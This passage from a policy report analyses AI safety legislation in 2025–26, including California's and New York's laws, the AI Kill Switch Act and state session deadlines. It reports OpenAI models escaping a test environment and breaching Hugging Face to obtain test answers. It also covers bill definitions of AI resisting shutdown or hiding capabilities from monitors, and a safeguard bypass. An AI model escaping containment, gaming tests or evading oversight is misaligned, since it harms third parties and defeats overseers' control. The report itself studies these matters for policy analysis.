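| HB 3506 | Safety protocol, new risk assessment every 90 days, annual audits | Failed |
| SB 3502 / SB 3590 | Product liability for AI developers | Failed |
| SB 3444 | Protection from liability for developers that publish safety documents | Failed |

HB 4799 and SB 3312, which failed, were milder than SB 315, which passed, but all three shared the title "Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act" and much of their content. Legislators had probably moved their work into SB 315 and let the other versions lapse, so this outcome does not necessarily contradict the idea that milder bills are easier to pass. A researcher who counted each bill as an independent attempt would record that the milder bills failed and the stricter one passed, when all three were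 part of one negotiation that ended with audits.

SB 3444 is a better example of a bill failing on its merits. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harm unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have been very valuable to AI companies, but the legislature didn't pass the bill.

### What companies get in return

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session concern AI auditors. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules to keep them independent. In its original 2025 version, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, offered developers a defense in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI if a state-approved private body had certified their safety practices. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists AI auditing among the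 subjects of the bills that Newsom had to decide on by 30 September 2026.

The two bills are hard to rank by strictness. A register of auditors costs a frontier developer almost nothing, but it can make a later audit mandate more practical, because a state can't demand audits if nobody is qualified to do them. The original SB 813 added outside scrutiny but reduced the legal risk that makes companies careful. Whether it would have made AI safer depends on how demanding the certifiers were, and companies could have chosen a lenient one.

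If a bill like this passes with company support, that is weak evidence that legislatures are becoming stricter, but if it fails despite that support, companies are less powerful than their critics think. The failure of SB 3444 in Illinois already suggests that even legislators who are open to compromise can reject a bill that favors developers too much. A smaller concession, such as the delay before the Illinois audits, is easier to defend.

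Strict measures have had more success when they protect children. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent audits of chatbots for child safety, a year after the legislature removed audits from SB 53. In October Hochul signed a law on companion chatbots. Its penalties for unsafe behavior with children could include shutting down the chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). It helps that the harm is familiar, the victims are identifiable, and a chatbot company can lose one product without having to stop developing models.

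### Mild bills that failed, and strict ones that went nowhere

Utah's HB 286 failed even though it was mild and its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a state with large Republican majorities. The bill was much closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047. It called for transparency, reporting and a plan to protect children, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, and the session ended without its passing.

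The president has no formal role in a state legislature, but his party's legislators may not want a public fight with him. The administration had also threatened to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold federal broadband money. Brennen notes that a December 2025 executive order recommended exempting child safety laws from federal preemption. Eight states under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, but none passed a frontier safety law. Utah's session lasts only 45 days, so HB 286 might have run out of time anyway, but White House opposition probably made a large difference.

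Other states were slow even without such pressure. Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah considered bills on catastrophic risk in 2026, but only Illinois had passed one by July. By the end of that month, both chambers in Massachusetts had passed an economic development bill that included annual audits, but it had not yet become law. Connecticut enacted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Mild bills are more likely to pass than strict ones, but they can still easily fail.

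Strict bills usually attract much less attention. New York's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, A 3356, would have required registration and a license for high-risk advanced systems and banned some systems outright. It went to the Assembly's science and technology committee and appears to have died there. Another New York bill, A 8833, would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries, even if they had been careful, but it failed too. There was no veto message to explain why, and no public campaign comparable to the one against SB 1047.

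These failures are hard to interpret. The committee may have disliked the licensing bill, or it may have preferred to work on RAISE. If the sponsor was only taking a position and never pushed for a vote, the bill's failure isn't evidence of how much resistance a serious effort would meet.

### What the comparisons can establish

Public opinion probably favored AI safety rules in all of these states, although few pollsters asked about the exact bills. Without a state where the public was indifferent or opposed for comparison, these cases can't show how much opinion matters. Public support could still have been essential, since Newsom might have signed nothing in 2025 if voters had been indifferent to AI risk. General support for regulation may explain why there was a law at all, while the governor's preferences may explain how strict it was.

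The other possible causes tend to change together:

| Bill | Strictest duties when it reached its decisive stage | Leading AI companies | Decisive executive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, duty of care | Mostly opposed | Governor against | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Framework, incident reports | Anthropic in favor | Governor in favor | Law |
| RAISE Act | Ban on releasing dangerous models | OpenAI and Anthropic favorable after the changes | Governor wanted a milder law | Law after amendment |
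| SB 315 | Annual audits | OpenAI in favor | Governor in favor | Law |
| HB 286 | Safety and child protection plans | No clear common position | White House against | Failed |

In every row the executive got roughly the outcome they wanted. But Newsom's objections to SB 1047 may have come from the companies, which objected because the bill was strict. Five cases are too few to separate the influence of the executive, the companies and the bill's strictness, especially since all five bills are prominent and most bills die in committee with little notice.

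Changes within a single bill, such as the addition and later removal of an audit provision in SB 53, are more informative than differences between states. Company letters and negotiating drafts could show who asked for each change and what they offered in exchange.

Responsiveness to public opinion would be easier to compare across states if their legislatures considered the same text. Massachusetts' S. 2630 already copies California's law almost word for word, and other legislatures could easily do the same. Researchers would need perhaps a dozen such states to learn much, and would have to include states where the bill never got a hearing.

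## Shutdown, pause and safety bills in Congress

Shutdown mandates disappeared from the leading state bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but members of Congress revived the idea in 2026. By September they had proposals for a government-ordered shutdown, a shutdown switch controlled by companies, a national system of audits, and a ban on superintelligence. None had become law by early December.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

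Lieu and Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The draft bill the sponsors posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, although they presented the bill as a response to the breach.

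The U.S. House of Representatives text requires companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The government's emergency power would work in five steps:

1. A "covered incident" occurs. This can be an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding what it can do or is doing from a monitoring system, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.
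2. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that the incident has occurred.
3. The secretary orders a proportionate response, which could be anything from suspending a few accounts to a full shutdown.
4. The company obeys, preserves the model and its records, and warns users if it can. The department checks that the company has complied, and reports to Congress.
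5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force during this time. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order if it files within 60 days.

Some of these incidents involve no damage, so the government could act early, though not on a prediction. Lieu's office said the power covered any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text a model that had only shown dangerous abilities would not qualify.

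The definition of loss of control is also very broad. AI agents often do things their operators didn't intend, and most of these mistakes are trivial. The secretary would have to decide which ones warranted an order, limited mainly by the word "proportionate".

The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for coverage, would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, while a company with $50 billion would take almost seven years to owe a full year's revenue. The largest developers might therefore worry more about another provision, which lets the department ask the attorney general to take them to court.

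### Arguments for and against a government switch

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that it would make AI development safer without slowing it down. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, compared the bill to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu compared it to crash testing and said it would apply after a company had built its model, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

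The government has already improvised something close to a shutdown order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls later that month. H.R. 9917 would at least state what triggers an order, require the order to be proportionate and set a timetable for appeals.

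But the same episode could make people less willing to give the government a stronger power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other countries, which also rely on American models, were becoming wary of Washington's control over those models, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

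Giella reported that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objected to shutdown mandates in general, arguing that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. If he is right, requiring an off switch would add little safety for now, but it would also cost companies little. Monitoring doesn't replace the switch either, since somebody has to be able to act on the results.

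### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach

The bill's most awkward feature is its exclusion for testing. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the breach happened during a deliberate evaluation.

The text is slightly less clear than that. It defines red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, as taking place "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the models reached the internet. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, so OpenAI would have had a strong case.

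OpenAI could also have argued that an unreleased model was not covered technology, because the revenue test is based on what a company earns from offering the technology to others. The Department of Homeland Security could deal with this by rule, since the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technologies. It has no similar power over the definition of an incident, so closing the testing gap would probably take an amendment.

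This gap affects more than one case. In August, Lieu cited further hacks by AI models as a reason to pass the bill that year. CNBC reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had hacked other companies, but these incidents also happened during cybersecurity testing. The export-control case may not fit either, because finding a way around a model's safeguards isn't clearly one of the four kinds of incident.

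Some exclusion makes sense because developers provoke dangerous behavior on purpose to find it before release, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a government order. A narrower exclusion could cover behavior that stays inside the test environment but not an escape from it. The sponsors may not have had time to redraft the bill, since OpenAI disclosed its models' role only two days before they introduced it.

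The bill also deliberately leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Lieu said it wouldn't affect them because the company that released them can no longer fix every copy.

Voters who support an off switch because they heard about the Hugging Face breach would probably expect the law to cover similar breaches, but H.R. 9917 as written might not.

### Kennedy's bill and a single objection

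Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a milder version in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to include a kill switch in any advanced AI model they sell in the United States, but would let them decide when to use it. He told Semafor that he didn't know whether anyone would object. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the lame-duck session too.

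On Wednesday, 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Paul worried about search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action.

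Senators never voted on the bill, although headlines reported that the Senate had blocked it. A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so the outcome is very little evidence of how many senators would support an off switch. However, The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* had reported bipartisan pushback before the request.

A mild and popular bill failed mostly because the procedure let one reluctant senator block it, regardless of public support. The ordinary route takes much longer, and few legislative days remained before the elections. The bill was also too new for any committee to have fixed its wording. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy planned to introduce it that same Wednesday.

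Paul's complaint that Kennedy's bill was too broad also had some substance. The bill is milder than H.R. 9917 because it does not let the government order a shutdown, but Paul thought its open-ended mandate could reach ordinary software throughout the economy. H.R. 9917 largely avoids this problem by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue. If Kennedy adopted similar thresholds and Paul still objected, wording would clearly not be his main concern.

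Another explanation may be that Kennedy mainly wanted to take a public position. A unanimous consent request takes a senator a few minutes and attracts a lot of press coverage. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that after the objection he called his bill imperfect but necessary and complained about his colleagues' "ice cold, lazy butts". But he had chosen the version he thought had the best chance, which he would have had less reason to do if he only wanted attention. His next steps, particularly whether he asks for a hearing, would be better evidence of his motives.

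H.R. 9917 faces the same obstacle. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if the House passed it quickly, Paul or any other senator could refuse unanimous consent. A senator who distrusts federal power would find more to dislike in it than in Kennedy's bill. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post, which should help him get the bill onto the agenda in 2027 but gives him no power over the Senate.

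### A pause on AI development

The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further: it would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of voters supported the bill. The AI Policy Institute found similar support for a temporary ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but far less when safeguards were an option.

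In early December, Sanders told the Senate that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency. That week, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign was modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and had a budget of at least $1 million. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation.

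Aroneanu is right that Congress is slow compared with AI companies. But to pass a legally binding pause, Congress would first have to overcome its usual obstacles. The argument that a pause would give Congress more time works better for a pause that companies agree to or that a president can impose under existing law.

### The FRONTIER Act and its redraft

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as H.R. 9917. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the bill's main duties, which grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and documents describing each model. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. The bill's strictest part would let the commerce secretary suspend development,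 but most of the text resembles the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill would also make licensed assessors largely immune from lawsuits over harm from the systems they assess, except in cases of willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. This immunity could persuade more firms to become assessors, but it would weaken one of their reasons to be thorough. The bill exempts assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public couldn't easily check their work.

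Preemption of state laws has caused the most trouble. Obernolte and Trahan presented the original limits as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but Trahan's November outline would displace only the weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, her redraft would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

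The new version could win over Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. But it could lose Republican cosponsors and AI companies, who may have supported the original largely because it would replace state laws. Without them, the bill could become stricter and easier to pass in a Democratic House, but harder to get through the Senate or past the president. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports both this bill and H.R. 9917, had called for a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

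### Where the bills stood

| Bill | Strictest main provision | Sponsors | Committee action | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Government-ordered shutdown | Lieu, plus 12 cosponsors by late October (10 Democrats and 2 Republicans) | Referred to House Homeland Security | Not passed; still in committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Company-controlled switch | Kennedy (Republican) | Kennedy sought passage without waiting for a committee | Not passed; Paul objected on 16 September |
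| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Government power to suspend development | Obernolte, plus 5 cosponsors (3 Democrats and 2 Republicans) | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and to House Science | Not passed; Trahan had outlined a redraft |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | No timetable for a vote in mid-September | Not passed |

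The cosponsor dates come from PolicyRisk, and the FRONTIER Act's referrals come from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). H.R. 9917 has more supporters overall, but the FRONTIER Act has a larger number and share of Republican supporters. Neither bill is close to the 218 signatures needed to force a bill out of committee.

None of these four bills passed, so they are weak evidence about whether milder bills do better in Congress. Only Kennedy's bill, the mildest, reached the Senate floor, but he could bring it there just by asking.

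### Did the breach open a window?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that three things must come together before Congress takes up a problem it has long ignored. Officials must notice the problem, specialists must have a proposal ready, and political conditions must be favorable. When this happens, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. People who have promoted a proposal for years then present it as the solution to whatever problem has just become urgent.

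A disaster can open such a window. Thomas Birkland studied these "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest worse harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn about the event at nearly the same time.

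The Hugging Face breach fits most of this definition, but the harm was small. The intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models. Nobody died, and the main victim was a technology company that few voters had heard of, so the breach mattered mostly as a warning and was easier to ignore than a disaster would have been.

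Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout when she and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. Senator Josh Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions in a letter about a Senate subcommittee's plans to investigate the breach, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on them.

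But the breach produced fewer new ideas than the number of bills suggests. The draft of H.R. 9917 already existed, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting that month. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency, as Henrys reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Kingdon's theory predicts this, because a detailed bill takes more than two days to write. The breach therefore probably affected the proposals' publicity more than their content.

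The dates on which members joined H.R. 9917 are another clue:

| Date in 2026 | New cosponsors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 1 | 1 |
| 15 September | 2 | 3 |
| 1 October | 6 | 9 |
| 5 October | 2 | 11 |
| 19 October | 1 | 12 |

The later sign-on dates fit better with an accumulation of events, including more hacks by AI models, warnings from company insiders and an approaching election, than with the breach alone. If the breach alone had driven support, more members would probably have signed on in late July, although the summer recess may explain some of the delay. Several small incidents may build as much support as one large one, but twelve members are too few to be sure.

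The absence of a law by December is weak evidence against the theory. Kingdon and Birkland mainly explain how problems reach the agenda, which doesn't guarantee that a law will pass. Less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, but it took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989. Both of those cases ended in a law, so they don't show how often Congress passes no law after a disaster.

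The political conditions for passing a bill were missing in 2026. Republican leaders favored innovation over new safeguards, Trump opposed rules that might slow the industry, and the sponsors disagreed about preemption. The breach couldn't change any of this quickly. A more harmful incident might have, and a smaller one might be enough under the new majorities in 2027.

Legislators can also misread an event, and a law written in response could easily target the wrong problem. When outages hit email, air travel and banking in November, some people renewed their calls for kill switches, but officials concluded that the failures weren't a cyberattack.

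### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives responded differently in September, signing a voluntary accord on AI. The executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord's main measures include internal and external safety audits, and it leaves open the possibility of regulation later.

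Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies had already voluntarily promised to show new AI tools to the authorities before release, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). In June, an executive order had asked developers to take part in tests of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and regards the industry as vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries. The best argument for his approach is speed. Companies can hire auditors without waiting for a committee chair, 60 senators or a new agency. They can also change the tests as AI changes, while Congress might take years to amend a law. And the leading American developers have signed the accord, including some that have fought strict bills.

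Critics answer that a company can abandon a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, warned that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized self-policing more broadly after questioning Huang about Nvidia and China, arguing that his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. An auditor under a voluntary accord can advise a company to stop but cannot legally force it to.

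The accord didn't cause the bills to stall, because Paul had stopped Kennedy's bill about two weeks before it and the House bills had been in committee since July. But the accord could make a law harder to pass in 2027, because a reluctant senator can point to it and ask why Congress needs to do more. In the spatial model, the accord acts like a mild existing law, which makes a strict bill less attractive to the pivots.

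It could also help supporters of mandatory audits, because companies that already pay for outside auditors have less to lose from a legal requirement. If the signatories oppose the audit provisions in Trahan's redraft, which would legally require what they have already promised to do, they probably want to remain free to stop.

Purser was nevertheless more optimistic about a federal law in December than she had been a year earlier. She said the public was paying more attention and new state laws were putting pressure on Congress to act.

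## State session deadlines

State laws can put pressure on Congress only if legislatures pass them in time. Most legislatures set cut-off dates for bills, and a bill that misses one usually dies without anyone voting against it.

Colorado normally allows each legislator five bills a year, so sponsoring one on AI leaves four for other subjects. Most states set a deadline for introducing bills and a later one for committees to finish with them. The crossover deadline, often around the middle of the session, is the last day a chamber can pass its own bills and send them to the other chamber. Bills that cost money may face a separate fiscal deadline. At adjournment, unfinished bills die or, in about half the states, carry over from the first year of a two-year term to the second.

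Leaders can waive many of these dates. Worcester Business Journal's *House Senate pass internal reforms amid audit push* reports that Massachusetts legislators regularly suspend their own rules when top Democrats want to, especially near deadlines. Deadlines therefore constrain ordinary sponsors much more than leaders, who decide which late bills get an exception.

### California's calendar

These were the main dates for a bill introduced in California in 2026:

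| Date | Rule | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Last day to introduce a bill | Legislators who already have a draft |
| 15 May | Fiscal committees must finish with their own chamber's bills | The appropriations chair |
| 29 May | House-of-origin deadline: each chamber must pass its own bills | Floor leaders and undecided members |
| 14 August | Fiscal committees must finish with the other chamber's bills | The second appropriations chair |
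| 28 August | The final text must be public, to allow 72 hours before a vote on the last day | Anyone whose support the sponsor still needs |
| 31 August | Last day to pass bills | Leaders, and opponents who can use up time |
| 30 September | Last day for the governor to sign or veto | The governor |

A costly bill goes through the suspense file twice, once in each chamber. In August 2024, the two appropriations committees considered more than 800 bills in a day and held back about a third of them. SB 1047, the bill with the shutdown mandate, advanced only with amendments that removed its planned oversight body. The committee was officially reviewing the bill's cost to the state, but the sponsor made his largest concessions on safety policy at its deadline.

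The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before his deadline. By then the legislature had adjourned and could no longer offer him a milder version. The bill also couldn't carry over to the next year, because this was the second year of the term. SB 53 reached the same stage in the first year of the next term, so if negotiations had collapsed before the final votes, its sponsor could have tried again with the same bill in January. That may have made it easier for him to refuse a bad deal, although he still gave up the audits.

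### New York's long wait for a signature

New York's legislature usually finishes in June, but the governor may not decide on its bills until December. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill while the legislature is in session. The ten days start when the legislature delivers the bill. By custom, it delivers bills in batches over the rest of the year, at a pace agreed with the governor's office. After a final adjournment, the governor has 30 days, and any bill the governor doesn't sign in that time fails.

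| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 in California |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, having agreed changes with legislators |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |

The delay of more than six months helped Hochul. In June no state had a frontier safety law for her to copy, but by December she could point to California's milder one. Legislators could have sent her the act in the summer and forced a decision within ten days, but she might have vetoed it. They appeared to have enough votes to override a veto, but New York's legislature almost never attempts an override.

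The arrangement also depends on trust, because the governor signs the bill before the legislature passes the agreed changes. Legislators have good reason to keep their word, since the same governor will decide on their bills the following December.

In some states, a bill becomes law if the governor does not act on it. AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's chatbot safety bill would become law if the governor took no action within the ten days allowed. A Tennessee governor who dislikes a popular bill therefore has to veto it publicly or let it become law.

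### Short sessions

Virginia's legislature meets for 60 days in even-numbered years and usually about 46 in odd-numbered ones. Its governor can send bills back with proposed amendments, and legislators return about six weeks after adjournment to vote on them. The governor still has a lot of influence, but unlike in New York, the legislature votes on the changes before the bill becomes law.

Utah limits its legislative session to 45 days. A mild bill with no serious opponents can easily pass in that time, and in 2025 the legislature passed more than 500 bills, or over 11 a day. But when the White House opposed HB 286, the frontier safety bill, in February 2026, only about three weeks of the session remained. If the legislature sat all year, the bill's sponsor could have spent the spring negotiating.

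The Texas legislature meets for 140 days in odd-numbered years. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it wasn't due back until January 2027. Only the governor could have called a special session before then, and he would have chosen its subjects. The state therefore couldn't easily have passed any law soon after the breach, whether hasty or good.

Deadlines in Texas also kill bills that nobody objects to. In May 2017, members of the conservative Freedom Caucus, angry that their own bills hadn't advanced, used House procedure to knock more than 100 mostly uncontroversial bills off the calendar just before a deadline. Some survived as amendments to other bills, but the sponsors of the rest had to wait two years to try again.

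### Research on limited time

Gary Cox's essay *The Organization of Democratic Legislatures* (2006) explains why scarce floor time gives leaders power. Every bill needs some of that time, and if every member could bring up any bill and talk about it without limit, the chamber would finish very little. Legislatures therefore give a few people control of the schedule.

In a hypothetical chamber with ten hours left in its session, an uncontested bill takes five minutes, but opponents can keep a disputed one on the floor for five hours. If the leader schedules the disputed bill, there is no time for 60 uncontested bills. With a month left, the same debate might not displace any. The number of bills displaced depends on how long opponents are willing and able to talk, not on how strict the disputed bill is.

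Deadlines also encourage people to wait. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker had pairs of volunteers divide a prize within a fixed time, and many agreements came in the final seconds. Legislators also have committees and voters to consider, but like the volunteers, they have a reason to hold out because the other side may concede first. A rush at the end of a session is therefore weak evidence that legislators were lazy or disorganized earlier.

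In *Who Blinks First?* (2009), Thad Kousser and Justin Phillips studied whether governors or legislatures concede in budget negotiations by comparing the budgets governors proposed with the ones states enacted. Governors did better against legislatures with short sessions, whose members had other jobs to return to and couldn't sustain a long standoff. In a later book, they argued that governors have less power over ordinary bills, because a state must have a budget but can go without any particular law.

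This suggests that a governor who wants a strict AI law can't use the session deadline to force legislators to pass one, since they can adjourn without acting. A governor who wants to weaken a bill is in a much better position. But these studies cover budgets and laboratory games, and AI bills may work differently.

### Massachusetts: a popular measure inside a large bill

For almost three decades, 31 July of the second year of the session was the last day for major business in Massachusetts. Legislators set that deadline in 1995, after their predecessors waited until after an election to give themselves a 55% pay raise and then approved a tax cut that many people saw as the governor's reward for agreeing to the raise. In 2024, legislators missed the deadline on many of their priorities and had to suspend the rules to finish. They changed the rules the following year, and the Massachusetts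 Legislature's *Joint Rules Agreement of the 194th General Court of Massachusetts* now allows formal sessions to continue after 31 July for a few purposes, including votes on compromises from conference committees formed by that date.

The AI rules went into an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) gives the official history:

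| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The House passes its version, 148 to 2 |
| 16 July | A Senate committee replaces the text with its own |
| 24 July | The Senate passes its version |
| 30 July | The House rejects the Senate's changes, and the two chambers appoint a conference committee |
| 5 January 2027 | Last day to pass a compromise |

Only the Senate's version contained AI safety rules, so the 148 to 2 vote in the House is no evidence of support for them. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the committee's text would have required large frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, let the attorney general sue those that broke the rules, and set up a commission to consider whether to require outside audits.

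Senators apparently made the rules stricter during the two days of debate. By 29 July, MTF (2026), a bulletin from the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation, described a bill with third-party auditing standards for companies with revenue above $500 million. The committee's text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), had $100,000 for local development grants, but the version that passed had $222 million, with more than 160 local projects. Many senators therefore had a reason to vote for the bill whatever they thought of AI.

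The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports that 75% of registered voters supported a proposed package of state AI rules and 13% opposed it. The pollster drew its 1,264 respondents from the state's voter file and reached them by telephone, text and online, which is a better method than an opt-in panel. Support for nine individual requirements ranged from 77%, for fines of up to $1 million per violation, to 90%, for reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours. Seventy percent of voters said Massachusetts should lead, and 15% preferred to let other states go first.

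Anthropic, which paid for the poll, has supported similar laws elsewhere and already publishes a safety framework, so most of the nine requirements would require little new work from it. None of the nine was an outside audit. The interviews ended on 1 July, two weeks before the Senate released its text, so the 75% figure can't measure opinion of the bill that passed. It is decent evidence of support for the framework and reporting rules, but weaker evidence of support for the audits.

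Agency Checklists' *Poll Finds Strong Support for AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the pollster postponed the release of its results from 8 July to 20 July. The new date was four days after the Senate's proposals came out and two days before the debate began. Whatever the reason for the change, senators heard about the poll when it could help its sponsor most.

The Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group, wrote to legislative leaders on 31 July. In Mahoney (2026), *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, it asked the negotiators to drop or substantially revise the testing and audit requirements. It also supported $75 million for AI and emerging technologies, cheaper business registration and several housing measures. The council wanted the bill to pass, so it needed only to persuade a few negotiators to leave out one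 part.

The AI rules also competed with many other proposals. MTF counted 231 policy proposals that only the Senate had included and 142 that only the House had included. Senate negotiators would have to give up some of the 231 to get the others, and could trade the audits for a housing measure without anyone voting on the audits separately. One of the Senate's three negotiators, Barry Finegold, had publicly championed the AI rules, which should help their chances. But a dispute over an unrelated provision, such as the Senate's change to a tax-refund law, could keep the whole bill from passing.

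The bill was still pending after 31 July. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reports that it was still in conference on 16 November and that a State House reporter saw "no real sense of urgency". Neither chamber held a roll call in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

The other negotiations weren't going much better. Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026) counts 13 bills stuck in conference, including an energy bill whose negotiators hadn't met for 124 days. WHDH's *State lawmakers reach preliminary agreement for statewide school cellphone ban* (2026) reports that one committee did reach a preliminary deal on banning cellphones in schools.

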